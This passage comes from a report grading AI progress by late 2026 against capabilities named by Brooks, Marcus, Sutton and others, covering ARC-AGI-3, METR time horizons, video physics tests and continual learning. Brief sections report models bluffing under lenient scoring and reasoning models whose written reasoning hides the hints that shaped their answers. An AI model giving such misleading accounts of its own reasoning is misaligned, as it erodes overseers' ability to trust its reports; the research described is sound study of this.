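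Astra's two scores differ for a similar reason. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* (2026) explains that the Standard harness lets the model carry forward notes it chooses to keep, while the Provider Adapter also preserves its reasoning between turns and compresses long conversations. François Chollet, a co-founder of ARC Prize, considered general-purpose settings fair if they were not developed for the test and were available to any user. People playing a game also remember what they were just thinking, so it is reasonable to compare the Provider Adapter score of 99.9% with theirs. The lower score still shows how much Astra's learning depends on keeping a long record of its own thoughts.

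This kind of memory differs from a harness built for one game. With a hand-made harness, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 97.1% on a game the harness was designed for and 0% on an unfamiliar one. Brooks and Marcus had both wanted to build in some useful structure. This result suggests that structure can be too specific to help on new games, but it is little evidence for or against building in broad components such as objects or causality.

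Astra's efficiency is comparable to people's in one respect, the number of actions it takes. ARC Prize found that it used fewer actions than the median tested person on 96% of levels. But the score doesn't count thinking, and the run that scored 99.9% cost about $19,000, far more than anyone would pay a person to play the same puzzle games.

Two other results suggest caution. Anthropic developed Opus 5 after the format of ARC-AGI-3 became public, so the company could have trained it on similar games. Guanghan Ning's private puzzle games, called Witness, test for this. Opus 5 improved much less on them than on ARC-AGI-3, according to The Decoder. In one game with familiar mechanics, it wrote out the hidden rules before its first move, but in another, which combined rules in a less familiar way, it did worse than the older Opus 4.8. In July, *The Epoch Brief* (2026), from the research institute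 Epoch AI, reported little evidence that models learned from experience when they repeatedly played the complex board game *Earthborne Rangers*. Both tests came before Astra, which rose from almost nothing on ARC-AGI-3 and might also do better on these.

Machines have partly achieved learning within a prompt. They can learn a word from a definition and a simple game from a few hundred moves or fewer, but nobody has yet shown that they learn this way across the range of things people learn. Most of the progress came from larger models and better reasoning, and general-purpose memory settings also helped.

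### A child's words and a model's

Learning within a prompt relies on an enormous amount of earlier training. *Findings of the BabyLM Challenge* (Warstadt, Mueller and colleagues, 2023) notes that children acquire language from fewer than 100 million words, while large language models typically need a thousand to ten thousand times as much. Meta trained Llama 3, released in 2024, on over 15 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words), about 150,000 times a child's 100 million words.

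This comparison is unfair to the models in some ways. Children also see, touch and act, and Llama 3 can discuss law and chemistry in several languages, which no child can. Evolution may also have given children a head start, much as engineers gave one to the stroke-based handwriting program.

Still, Lake and colleagues asked for machines that learn as much as people do from as little data, and engineers mostly got around the problem by training on more. So the most useful part of the learning item has arrived, but the question that interested the cognitive scientists, how a small child learns so much from so little, remains open.

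### Planning with a learned model

In 2018, Sutton and Barto considered agents that plan with a learned model rare, but DeepMind soon built one, MuZero. *Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model* (Schrittwieser, Antonoglou et al., 2020) explains that, unlike AlphaGo Zero, MuZero had to learn the consequences of moves from play. Its model predicts the reward, how promising a situation is, and which moves are worth considering. Only these matter for planning, so the model doesn't try to reproduce the whole board or screen. MuZero played Go, chess and shogi at least as well as the earlier program that had the rules, and also did very well at Atari games.

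Hafner, Pasukonis and colleagues extended this approach to less orderly worlds in *Mastering Diverse Control Tasks through World Models* (2025). Their program, DreamerV3, learns a model of its environment and practises on the outcomes the model predicts for its actions. It learned to find diamonds in Minecraft without any human examples, even though the task takes a long series of steps and rewards are rare.

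These agents pass the test that Sutton and Barto's remark implies, using a mechanism that researchers designed to combine a learned model with planning. The agents learned the contents of the model from experience, as Hassabis and colleagues had wanted.

Astra's success at ARC-AGI-3 involved a different kind of model. ARC Prize observed that Astra wrote down the mechanics of an unfamiliar game as logical rules and invented its own shorthand for tracking the state and planning moves. McCarthy wanted programs to reason with such descriptions but assumed that people would have to write many of them, whereas Astra, a general language model, wrote its own.

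### When the future depends on a few millimetres

Video generators are another candidate for a general predictive model. They learn from huge numbers of videos to continue a scene from its first frame, and some companies want to use them to train robots. *The Flip Test* (Luo, Yu and colleagues, 2026) checked whether their videos depend on the details that determine what would really happen.

The test uses pairs of nearly identical pictures that lead to opposite outcomes. In one pair, the first picture shows a box a few millimetres short of the point where it would tip off a table, and the second shows it just past that point. A model solves a pair only if both of its videos show the right outcome. Guessing would solve 25% of the pairs, and a model that always shows the same outcome would solve none.

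The best of 11 video models, Google's Gemini Omni Flash 1.1, solved 18.3% of the picture pairs. It solved 31.3% of the pairs based on real scenes, but no model solved more than 5.3% of the simulated ones. The models did worse than guessing because they usually showed the same outcome for both pictures. They were about as likely to show a different outcome after a harmless shift of the box as after one that made it fall. Larger models and models trained specially for physics did little better.

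Luo and colleagues then tried to find which step fails by giving the same pictures to other kinds of systems and by giving the video models the answer.

| System, tested on pairs based on real scenes | Pairs solved |
|---|---|
| Guessing | 25.0% |
| Best video model | 31.3% |
| Best video model, told the outcome | 86.7% |
| Language model that looks at the picture and answers in words | 87.3% |
| The same language model, writing code to measure the picture | 93.3% |

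The video models can usually draw the right future but can't identify which future is right. The language model, Gemini 4 Argon, mostly can, although it became unreliable close to the tipping point. Measuring the picture removed nearly all of these errors, leaving three on 480 simulated pictures. Adding a physics simulator as well changed only 4 of 761 predictions.

This is only weak evidence against the theory of mental simulation that Lake and colleagues favoured. The simulator added almost nothing once the system had measured the scene accurately, because the tasks were chosen so that a single quantity, such as how far a box sticks out, decides the outcome. A simulator might matter more for a tower of oddly shaped objects. Most of the "real" pictures were edited or staged, and the researchers, many of them at Google DeepMind, used Google's language models to judge the videos. But the difference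 between 31% and 87% is far too large to come from the judging.

Prediction has been partly achieved. Agents can learn a model of a game and use it to plan, but the models trained on the widest range of videos don't reliably capture cause and effect.

### Pearl's questions

*CLadder* (2023), by Jin, Chen and colleagues, tests models on Pearl's three levels (association, intervention and counterfactuals) with about 10,000 yes-or-no questions. Each question describes a small causal system in words, gives some probabilities, and has a definite answer in Pearl's mathematics. Some questions fit common sense, some contradict it, and some use invented words, so that a model can't rely on what it has read about smoking or medicine. GPT-4 answered about 62% correctly, where guessing would give 50%.

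Models did worse on counterfactual questions about pictures. Schulze Buschoff and colleagues showed them a diagram of two colliding balls and asked whether they agreed that one would have gone through a gate if the other had not been there. GPT-4V agreed completely every time. It did better when asked how many blocks in a tower would fall if one were removed, but its answers still differed significantly from people's.

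All these results come from old models. Language models have since improved so much at mathematics that CLadder's calculations are probably much easier for them, and 62% is not a reliable guide to their present level. Later evidence from pictures and video is less encouraging, since even Astra correctly answered only 58.2% of Guo and colleagues' questions about causes and the course of events.

Pearl's problem also requires choosing a causal diagram, not just calculating, and in the drug example no amount of computing power can show which diagram is right. A language model can choose one using what it has read, for instance that a drug can't change a patient's sex, but this doesn't help with a disease that nobody has studied.

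AI systems can now partly tell causes from correlations, but the evidence for this is thinner than for the other parts. Most of the progress came from general training on text, with some help from Pearl's own methods. GPT-4's score rose to about 70% when Jin, Chen and colleagues told it to identify the causal diagram, decide which level the question belonged to and write the question in Pearl's notation before calculating.

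## What has become of the capabilities that few named or that were disputed?

By late 2026, AI systems had gained far more of the capabilities that need only a computer than of those that need a body. On the scale used for the widely shared items, recombining words and phrases was met; language understanding, long tasks, programming and control over one's own reasoning were partly met; and continual learning and dexterity were open.

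### Reading a book and holding a conversation

Brooks's test of language was reading a book, because writers leave out what they expect readers to know. Even mathematicians, he noted, skip steps in their proofs. He gave a small example from translation, where "The telephone is working" and "The electrician is working" need different German verbs, *funktioniert* and *arbeitet*. Google and Bing already chose correctly in 2018, but translation programs had difficulty when the meaning depended on many sentences.

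Karpinska, Thai and colleagues tested something close to this in *One Thousand and One Pairs* (2024). People who had read recent novels wrote pairs of similar claims about them, one true and one false. A model received the whole novel and scored a point only if it judged both claims correctly, so guessing would earn 25%. The best model, OpenAI's GPT-4o, scored 55.8%. Models did much better when a single sentence was enough to judge a claim than when they had to combine evidence from across the book. The result shows that a model can process an entire novel and still make mistakes about its story, though later models have probably improved on this.

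Brooks also wanted a machine to understand language as well as a four-year-old does. He wrote that a child in a group of three or four people knows whom a remark is meant for without hearing a name, by watching faces and following people's gaze. She can also pick out one voice in a noisy room and notice when someone she knows sounds different from usual. A chatbot that exchanges typed messages with one person never has to do any of this, so its fluency is little evidence that a machine could.

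In 2018 Brooks predicted a conversational agent that would keep track of long-term context and avoid repeated patterns. He expected a laboratory demonstration in 2023 at the earliest and products in 2025. In *Predictions Scorecard, 2026 January 01*, Brooks (2026) credited ChatGPT with avoiding repeated patterns but not with keeping track of long-term context, and admitted he had been too optimistic.

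Brooks was also unhappy with the accuracy of language models. When he first used ChatGPT, he asked which library calls would let a program he was writing run on Apple's M1 chips. It gave detailed instructions with names that looked like Apple's, but the calls didn't exist. When he asked for the documentation, it apologized. ChatGPT had evidently learned how Apple names things, which takes some understanding of the subject, but not which names were real. That was an early version, and Brooks says newer coding assistants don't give him the same trouble.

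AI has partly achieved language understanding. Current models can answer questions about most ordinary text, which is much of what Brooks meant by reading. They are still weak at following long stories, taking part in group conversations, and distinguishing what is true from what only sounds right.

### How long a task can an agent finish?

Russell considered planning over long periods the most important of the breakthroughs still to come. The best-known measure of progress comes from METR, a research organization that tests AI systems. As METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains, skilled people first do a set of tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and METR records how long they take. It then gives the tasks to an AI agent and fits a curve that predicts the agent's chance of success from the human time. If a person needs time t,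 the curve has the form

p(t) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)ᵏ)

where k determines how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the chance of success is one half, so h is the *50% time horizon*.

METR put this horizon at 3.5 minutes for GPT-4, which OpenAI released in March 2023, and at 16 hours or more for an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, which METR evaluated in March 2026. This is at least eight doublings in three years. If h is exactly 16 hours and k is 1, the model should succeed at 94% of one-hour tasks, 80% of four-hour tasks and 20% of 64-hour tasks. But METR warned that values above 16 hours were unreliable with its tasks at the time, so the Mythos Preview figure is best read as a lower limit.

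*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) updated METR's results in November with longer and more open-ended tasks. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) relays a report by The Information that models such as GPT-6 Astra could now finish tasks that take a person about a working week. The length of tasks that models could finish was doubling roughly every 3.6 months.

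A 16-hour horizon describes how hard a task is, not how long the agent works on it. Agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete. An agent's chance of success also varies among tasks of similar length, so a 16-hour horizon doesn't mean an even chance on every 16-hour task. For example, an agent based on GPT-5 had a horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, it always succeeded at a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

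The tasks are also tidier than most work, because they come with complete instructions and a program can check the result. When METR had people judge the whole result instead of using automatic checks, performance dropped substantially. The November update included tasks that call for judgement. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR asked models to design new tests of AI systems, and its staff found none of them useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

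OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates how often the company's agents succeed at its own researchers' work. Between March and October, the estimated success rate rose from 23% to 46% on tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on tasks of four to eight hours. Results varied widely with the kind of work. The table combines OpenAI's figures with others from TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* (2026).

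| Work at OpenAI | Share that agents completed on their own |
|---|---|
| Monitoring the training of a model | 79% |
| Communication | 69% |
| Analysis | 58% |
| Building research infrastructure | 43% |
| Launching the training of a model | 35% |
| Writing the code that runs finished models | 25% |

Doubling a task's length lowered the success rate by about 11 percentage points in October, while the gap between the easiest and hardest kinds of work was 54 points. Length could explain some of that gap if monitoring tasks are short.

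In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, the technology writer Ramez Naam calculated that agents succeed 80% of the time on real tasks up to about 9 minutes long at Google and 16 minutes long at OpenAI. He raised the OpenAI figure to allow for ambiguous or impossible assignments. Estimates extrapolated from benchmarks were 33 to 41 times as long.

Part of this gap comes from how the comparison was made. METR times people who are new to a project, and someone who knows the project well may be up to ten times as fast. Naam also compared the companies' figures with other people's extrapolations rather than with METR's own measurements. But a tenfold difference doesn't explain a gap of 33 times or more, and the rest is probably because real work is much messier than METR's tasks. AI has partly gained the ability to do long tasks. Agents can finish well-defined software projects that take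 a person days, but they are much less dependable with everyday assignments.

These agents didn't need the formal options that Sutton and Barto described. Epoch AI's *METR Time Horizons* notes that most of the models METR tested ran in its general *scaffold*, a program that gives a model tools and lets it act, see the result and act again. No engineer defined when each subtask could start or had to stop. The model can write a plan in ordinary language, divide it into steps and decide when each step is done. It therefore acts at several levels, and it probably learned how from the plans and instructions in its training text and from practice on long tasks. Some coding agents also come with a to-do list or can hand parts of a job to copies of themselves, which is a built-in but very general form of hierarchy.

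METR calls a task long only if nobody can easily split it into independent pieces, so a thousand one-hour mathematics problems don't make a thousand-hour task. A typical long task is repairing a complex system in which each repair reveals another fault. Agents' success on such tasks is good evidence of the planning Russell wanted, but only within software, because no agent in METR's tests had to control a body.

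### Deciding what to think about

A *reasoning model* writes out its thoughts before answering and can write more for harder problems, whereas DQN did the same amount of calculation for every move. To train a reasoning model, engineers have a model attempt many problems with known answers, and a program rewards the attempts that reach the right answer. The kinds of thinking used in those attempts then become more common.

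*DeepSeek-R1* (2025), from the Chinese company DeepSeek, describes a model trained in this way without first seeing human-written examples of reasoning. During training, its score on a US mathematics competition rose from 15.6% to 71.0%, and its answers grew much longer. It also began to go back and check its own steps, which nobody had programmed it to do. This goes some way towards the self-directed thinking that Russell asked for.

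Early reasoning models wasted a lot of effort. In *Do NOT Think That Much for 2+3=?* (2024), Chen, Xu and colleagues report that one model worked out the sum in the title 13 times before it answered. In *Missing Premise Exacerbates Overthinking* (2025), Fan, Li and colleagues removed a necessary fact from mathematics problems. Reasoning models often wrote far longer answers than usual instead of saying that the problem couldn't be solved, and models not trained to reason this way noticed the missing fact more often. The second study directly tests McCarthy's entry on introspection, in which he asked that a program notice when it lacks information.

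Such behaviour may come from how engineers score models. If a right answer earns one point, and a wrong answer or "I don't know" earns nothing, a model should always guess. If a wrong answer instead loses three points, a guess with probability p of being right earns p − 3(1 − p) points on average, which is positive only if p is above 75%. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025), Kalai, Nachum and colleagues argued that most tests use the first kind of scoring and so lead models to bluff.

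OpenAI's figures from the same year show that models can learn to decline questions. On a test of obscure facts, its model o4-mini declined to answer 1% of the questions and got 75% wrong. GPT-5-thinking-mini declined 52%, got 26% wrong, and gave nearly as many right answers as o4-mini. It was clearly better at judging which questions it could answer correctly, though it still gave more wrong answers than right ones.

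Current agents therefore have partial control over their own thinking. They can work on a problem for hours, but they are weak at deciding which problems are worth the time. TechRadar reports that OpenAI's agents still struggle with research judgement and planning experiments, and that work that looks finished can contain mistakes people have to correct. An agent that managed its thinking well would spend some of its time finding those mistakes. Wasted effort is also expensive, since OpenAI's median researcher used $2,400 worth of agents' work a day in October, at list prices.

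### Continual learning

Of the ten, only Sutton and Barto listed continual learning, but many researchers and commentators now consider its absence a main obstacle. A language model's weights normally stay fixed after release, whereas a person who starts a new job keeps getting better at it.

The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel made the argument well known in *Why I Don't Think AGI Is Right Around the Corner* (2025). He compared working with a language model to teaching the saxophone by letting a student try once, sending her away at the first mistake, and writing notes for the next student, who has never played. Nobody would learn the saxophone this way, however good the notes were. METR's comparison with people who are new to a project supports his point. Performing as well as a capable newcomer is useful, but employers keep people partly because they get better as they learn the work.

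Brooks made a broader version of this complaint, writing that AI programs run when somebody wants something and have no continuing existence in between. AlphaGo, with 200 engineers looking after it, beat the Go champion Lee Sedol in 2016 without any idea that it was playing a game or that people exist. Brooks predicted that an AI system with an ongoing existence "at the level of a mouse" would not appear before 2030.

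Others doubt that the gap matters so much. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, told Patel in early 2026 that broad training and long prompts might take models most of the way without closing it. A model that can read a company's whole codebase in a few minutes may not need months to get to know it, and an agent can keep notes between sessions. These methods work best for knowledge that somebody can write down. A saxophonist's skill and a good editor's sense of what a particular newspaper will print are hard to put into words.

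Brooks thinks a language model would need both a memory of past episodes and continuous changes to its weights. Changing the weights is harder because new learning can still damage old knowledge. Lin, Zettlemoyer and colleagues measured this damage in *Continual Learning via Sparse Memory Finetuning* (2025) by teaching a model new facts and then testing it on questions it could answer before.

| How the model learned the new facts | Drop in its score on the old questions |
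|---|---|
| Training changed all the weights | 89% |
| Training changed only a small set of added weights | 71% |
| Training changed only selected memory slots | 11% |

The third method gives the network a large store of small memory slots, and each piece of text uses only a few of them. When new facts arrive, training changes only the slots that the new text uses unusually often compared with other text. The model learned as many new facts as with the other methods. The method resembles elastic weight consolidation but doesn't require marked boundaries between tasks.

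An 11% loss would still be serious if it happened every week. The experiment also tested the learning of facts, whereas a new employee mostly needs skills and judgement. Continual learning is still unsolved by Sutton and Barto's standard. AI companies have so far managed largely without it by releasing new models every few months and giving agents better notes.

### Hands

Brooks has scored his 2018 predictions every January. Most take the form "no earlier than", so slow progress can't prove them wrong, but a sudden success could. The table also draws on his mid-2026 update in *House Cleaning My January 1, 2018 Predictions*.

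| Prediction | Earliest date | Brooks's assessment in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Dexterous robot hands are generally available | 2030 | Very slow progress with fingers, much faster with suction |
| A robot can get around almost any US home | 2026 in a laboratory, 2030 as an expensive product | No laboratory demonstration |
| A robot can help an elderly person wash, use the toilet and get out of bed | 2028 | No reliable demonstration of even one of these |
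| A robot can carry a parcel from a van to inside the front door | 2025 in a laboratory, 2028 in use | No plausible demonstration |

The second row is surprising because Brooks thought in 2018 that, of his seven hard things, relating behaviour to maps was the closest to being solved. Some robot vacuum cleaners now navigate a single floor impressively, but they can't climb a step.

He expects the dexterity of robots in practical use to remain "pathetic" compared with human hands beyond 2036, though it may improve markedly. He blames the training methods. Companies mostly train robots on what a task looks like, but much of handling an object is feeling its weight and adjusting the force. In his terms, such robots are *situated*, meaning they respond to what is around them, but not properly *embodied*, because they ignore the forces between their bodies and the world.

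The success of suction fits this explanation. A soft cup bends to fit an object of unknown shape and holds it by suction, so once the robot has chosen a spot and an angle, it hardly needs to control the force. Packaging companies have helped by choosing plastics that the cups don't tear. This progress in handling parcels came largely from clever mechanical design and doesn't extend to handling shoelaces.

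Other results suggest that learning has achieved more than Brooks allows. *ALOHA Unleashed* (2024), by Zhao, Tompson and colleagues at Google DeepMind, describes a two-armed robot that learned from human demonstrations to tie shoelaces and hang up shirts. *A VLA That Learns From Experience* (2025) reports that the company Physical Intelligence trained robots to fold laundry in real homes, assemble boxes and make espresso. Practice on the job, with corrections from people, roughly halved the failures on some of the hardest tasks. Both groups used simple two-fingered grippers, which suggests, as the plastic reach grabber does, that better control may matter more than better hands.

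Brooks's list of what a six-year-old can do includes tying shoelaces and folding clothes. But he was asking for general dexterity, and a child doesn't need separate training for every new object. The people who built the robots also reported the results. Brooks has a stake too, since his company sells warehouse robots that roll. Dexterity remains unsolved, although its separate parts now look achievable.

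### Recombining familiar parts

The experiment by Lake and Baroni that Marcus cited in 2018 used a small artificial language called SCAN. Networks learned to turn commands into actions, so that "walk twice" became WALK WALK. In one version, the training data included "jump" only on its own but other verbs in every kind of phrase. A person would know at once how to jump twice. The networks got about 1% of the new commands that combined "jump" with other words right, although they were nearly perfect on ordinary test commands.

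Lake and Baroni found a remedy in *Human-Like Systematic Generalization Through a Meta-Learning Neural Network* (2023). They trained a standard network on a long series of small puzzles, each with different word meanings, so the network had to work out what each word did from a few examples instead of memorizing it. It then scored over 99% on "jump" commands and did about as well as people on puzzles with invented words. It still failed when the answer had to be longer than any in its training.

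Zhou, Schärli and colleagues solved that part too, in *Least-to-Most Prompting Enables Complex Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2022). They showed an OpenAI model 14 examples of how to break a long command into short ones and solve those in order. It got at least 99% right, compared with 16% when the examples showed only step-by-step reasoning. The model could already combine the parts, but it needed to be shown how to organize the work.

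*In-Context Learning and Induction Heads* (2022), by Olsson, Elhage and colleagues at Anthropic, also bears on Marcus's old copying experiment. It describes a mechanism that language models develop in training, which finds an earlier occurrence of the current word and copies whatever came next. Because the mechanism works for almost any word, it behaves much like the operations over variables that Marcus wanted engineers to build in. It arose through training, but in a network that engineers had designed so that one position can easily copy from another. The demand for compositional structure in language has therefore been met, and those who favored learning and those who favored built-in structure both deserve some credit.

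### Writing and debugging programs

Besides the list-reversing routine he sent to colleagues, Brooks tested himself on a short piece of code from TextEdit, a simple word processor on his Macintosh. The comment above the code described it as a sort. Within minutes, he worked out that it only compares two text encodings and that another procedure must do the sorting. He also guessed that TextEdit ran on other kinds of computer. He guaranteed that no AI program could have deduced this in 2018.

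Coding assistants now routinely explain code of this kind. Brooks had observed that a program's meaning is largely in its comments and the names people give to things, which earlier debugging programs ignored. A language model reads code as text, so those names help it much as they help a person. In January 2026, Brooks acknowledged that coding assistants had made "real progress", though in a narrow field.

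He had argued that a tool with this ability would be in every programmer's hands, and that test was met within eight years. Progress exceeded the author's expectations more on this item than on any other. Programming is still only partly met, though, because OpenAI's agents finished a quarter of the tasks that involved writing code to run its models.

### McCarthy's devices

Language models have partly acquired elaboration tolerance without most of the devices McCarthy proposed. A user can change the river puzzle by adding a sentence about the oars. English, which nobody had to design, also serves as a language for rough knowledge.

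A model can take in a new fact and still misuse it. In *GSM-Symbolic* (2024), Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues added irrelevant details to school mathematics problems. In one problem, Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday and twice Friday's number on Sunday, and five of Sunday's kiwis are smaller than average. The answer is 190, but several models subtracted the five small ones. Accuracy fell by up to 65%, and by 17.5% for o1-preview, the best reasoning model of the time. The smaller drop suggests that reasoning training helps, and later models have very likely improved further.

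McCarthy's methods still offer a guarantee that language models lack. His bird program is certain to withdraw a conclusion when someone adds an exception, while a language model will probably do so, but no one can prove it in advance. Language models have therefore partly achieved elaboration tolerance, and they did not need to treat contexts as objects to do it. A model can usually tell from the surrounding words whether "Holmes" is the judge or the poet.

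### Can anyone see how the answer came about?

Marcus complained that neural networks were opaque, and they have since grown thousands of times larger. Researchers can now trace some of what happens inside them. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic traced how a model added 36 and 59. One part of the network estimated the sum while another computed its last digit, 5, and together they gave 95. When asked how it got the answer, the model instead described the school method of carrying the one. The tracing gave a satisfying account for only about a quarter of the prompts the researchers tried.

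Reasoning models write out their thoughts, but the text can leave out what influenced the answer. *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (Chen, Benton and colleagues, 2025) tested this by adding hints to questions. When a hint changed a model's answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in 25% of cases and DeepSeek-R1 in 39%. In most of these cases, the written reasoning would have misled a reader about where the answer came from.

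Transparency remains an open problem by Marcus's standard. Developers have instead tried to make answers easier to check. Brooks pointed to Google's Gemini, which links to its sources, and predicted that useful language models would need many added mechanisms to constrain them.

### Who was right about built-in structure?

Most of the gains in language, everyday knowledge and recombining parts came from training larger networks on more text, without anyone building in a theory of objects or places. This is roughly what one would expect from Sutton's history of AI. It counts against Russell's view in 2022 that more data and computing power would not be enough for real understanding of language, at least for the large part of language that models now handle.

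The later gains in reasoning and long tasks also depended on checking answers automatically. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* finds faster progress on three measures, all concentrated in programming and mathematics. Companies deliberately trained models in these fields, where a program can check whether an answer is right. Progress did not speed up in the same way on another measure, of models working without outside tools, although Epoch AI had little earlier data for comparison. The failures on METR's judgement tasks fit this pattern, since no program can reliably distinguish a useful test from a useless one.

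People also build the checkers, tools and training environments. A program's tests, for example, contain their author's knowledge of what the program should do. Both sides can therefore cite the result as support for their view.

Marcus argued in *How o3 and Grok 4 Accidentally Vindicated Neurosymbolic AI* (2025) that models improved because companies had connected them to programs that manipulate symbols, such as code interpreters. The claim is reasonable, since he had long wanted to combine neural networks with symbols. But the tools are general, the models learned when to use them, and hardly any of the ten innate components he proposed in 2018 are built in.

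Sutton was dissatisfied for the opposite reason. In *Welcome to the Era of Experience* (2025), he and David Silver argued that language models rely too much on what people have already written. Their example was AlphaProof, a DeepMind system that began with about 100,000 formal proofs written by people and then generated 100 million more, with a program checking each step. They expect agents that learn from the results of their own actions to overtake those that mainly imitate people. Sutton therefore does not see the success of language models as full confirmation of his argument, because they too contain a great deal of human knowledge.

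Brooks still thinks that engineers should build in what they already know. Some companies train networks to learn a model of the world from video games, which he called "just wacky" because the games' own code already contains such a model. His objection is good if the aim is to reproduce the game, but weaker if the network should also learn about places that nobody has written code for. In 2018 Brooks asked whether enthusiasts for learning would want a neural network or a spreadsheet to calculate their pay. A language model can now write the spreadsheet, so the network works out what to calculate and ordinary software does the exact arithmetic.

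## Did wide agreement go with greater difficulty?

The grades, which cover 11 of the 20 items, give little evidence that the capabilities nearly everyone named were harder to achieve than the others.

| | Met | Partly met | Open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Widely shared items | None | Commonsense knowledge; learning from few examples; causal and predictive models | None |
| The rest | Compositional structure | Understanding language; long tasks; control over one's own thinking; programming; elaboration tolerance | Continual learning; dexterity |

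The three widely shared items all have the middle grade. The best and worst results both belong to items that fewer authors named.

### Fisher's exact test

To see whether votes and outcomes are related, one can reduce the grades to two, met and not fully met.

| | Met | Not fully met | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Widely shared items | 0 | 3 | 3 |
| The rest | 1 | 7 | 8 |
| All graded items | 1 | 10 | 11 |

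None of the widely shared items is met, against one in eight of the others. Fisher's exact test gives the probability of a difference at least this large if the grades had nothing to do with the votes. Imagine writing the eleven grades on cards, shuffling them, and dealing three to the widely shared items. If M of the N cards say "met", the probability that k of the n cards dealt say "met" is

P(k) = C(M, k) × C(N − M, n − k) / C(N, n)

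where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b things from a. Here N is 11, M is 1, n is 3 and k is 0, so the probability is 1 × 120 / 165, or 73%. The widely shared items can't do worse than none out of three, so there are no more extreme cases to add. Shuffled cards would produce this result about three times in four.

Researchers usually take a difference seriously only if the probability is below 5%. With so few items, the test could reach that level only if at least seven of the other eight were met, so it could have detected only a very large difference.

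### How far does the answer move?

Two of the grades, for programming and commonsense knowledge, are borderline. Programming could count as met because AI has passed Brooks's own test of it, and what remains difficult is partly specialist work. Commonsense knowledge could also count as met if judged only by written questions, on which the best models do about as well as people.

Learning is the broadest item that could be split. If its parts are counted separately, learning from few examples is on only five lists and is no longer widely shared, while reusing earlier knowledge still is. The last row below covers the nine ungraded items, such as curiosity and safety, counting all nine as met.

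| Change | Widely shared items met | Other items met | Chance of the widely shared items doing this badly or worse |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 of 3 | 1 of 8 | 73% |
| Programming is met | 0 of 3 | 2 of 8 | 51% |
| Commonsense knowledge is met | 1 of 3 | 1 of 8 | 95% |
| Both are met | 1 of 3 | 2 of 8 | 85% |
| The learning item is split | 0 of 3 | 1 of 9 | 75% |
| All nine ungraded items are met | 0 of 3 | 10 of 17 | 11% |

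No change brings the probability below 5%, not even the last, which is far too generous because Brooks knew of no robot that could get around almost any home. Regrading only commonsense knowledge reverses the direction, because one of the three widely shared items would then be met, compared with one of the other eight. Counting open items instead also reverses it, since two of the other eight are open and none of the widely shared items is.

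This small comparison is the report's own, and its percentages look more exact than they are. Fisher's test treats the grades as independent, but training large language models on text improved most of the eleven items at once. The comparison is also biased against popular items, because an item that attracts more tests has more chances to fall short. Researchers keep building harder tests of common sense, while the evidence on compositional structure comes mainly from a small artificial language and puzzles with invented words.

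### Four explanations

Perhaps the authors agreed because they recognized which problems were hard. Causal and predictive models fit this explanation best. Eight lists included them, the support hardly changed when dependent lists were merged, and the best video model still did worse than guessing on pairs of pictures with opposite outcomes. Dexterity fits worst, because only Brooks listed it and it is still unsolved after decades of work. Wide agreement was a fair guide to what would remain unfinished, but a problem's absence from most lists was a poor sign that it would be easy.

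Authors may instead have listed whatever was visibly failing when they wrote. This explanation fits the learning item best, since only lists from the deep learning years include it, and commonsense knowledge worst, since McCarthy had already listed it in 1996. It may also explain why only Sutton and Barto made continual learning an entry. Networks forgot old tasks in 2017 too, but replay buffers kept the forgetting from ruining their scores.

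Some items may have received both many votes and middling grades because they are broad. "Commonsense knowledge" includes knowledge about spilled coffee, cockroaches in wine glasses and other people's false beliefs, so almost any author could find something in it to ask for. A machine can also make great progress on such a broad item and still fail part of it, as GPT-6 Astra does when it misjudges a gap between parked cars. Continual learning fits this explanation worst, because it remains open even though it is specific enough for one experiment to test much of it.

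The remaining explanation is that a skill's difficulty depended on whether abundant text or automatic checking could teach it, which the votes didn't measure. Programming fits this explanation best. Brooks thought AI was nowhere near it, but people had already put huge amounts of code online, and a computer can check a program by running it. The tests with paired pictures also fit, because a language model that answered in words did far better than any video model.

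Continual learning is again the worst fit. It remains unsolved even though text is plentiful and a computer can mark the answers. This may be because continual learning is more a property of how a network learns than a skill it can pick up from examples.

By this explanation, AI systems could learn nine of the eleven items from text or automatic checks, and none of those nine is open. The other two, dexterity and continual learning, are both open. If the grades were shuffled at random, this match would occur once in 55 times, or 1.8%. But the items were sorted after their grades were known, which makes a low figure easy to get. If continual learning also counts as learnable, because there is plenty of text and scoring is simple, the figure rises to 18%. This explanation accounts for more of the grades than the other three, particularly the contrast between programming and dexterity, but a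 fair test would sort today's open problems now and wait to see which ones close.

### What did later authors keep?

Lists published since 2025 provide a partial check on these grades, because their authors had seen what large language models could do.

*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) defines artificial general intelligence (AGI) as AI that matches the versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult. It gives ten points to each of ten broad abilities from the Cattell–Horn–Carroll theory, psychologists' classification of human abilities based on about a century of test results. GPT-4 scored 27 out of 100 and GPT-5 scored 57. GPT-5 got full marks for mathematics and for reading and writing, but zero for storing new long-term memories. The total depends on the equal weights, and Hendrycks and colleagues recommend also reporting the score for each ability. The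 project's website had no newer scores as of August 2026, so the results don't cover the best current models.

The AAAI, a professional association of AI researchers, assembled a panel of 24 experienced researchers and surveyed 475 people, two-thirds of them from universities (AAAI, 2025). The Decoder's *Most AI researchers are skeptical about language models achieving AGI* summarizes the gaps the panel identified.

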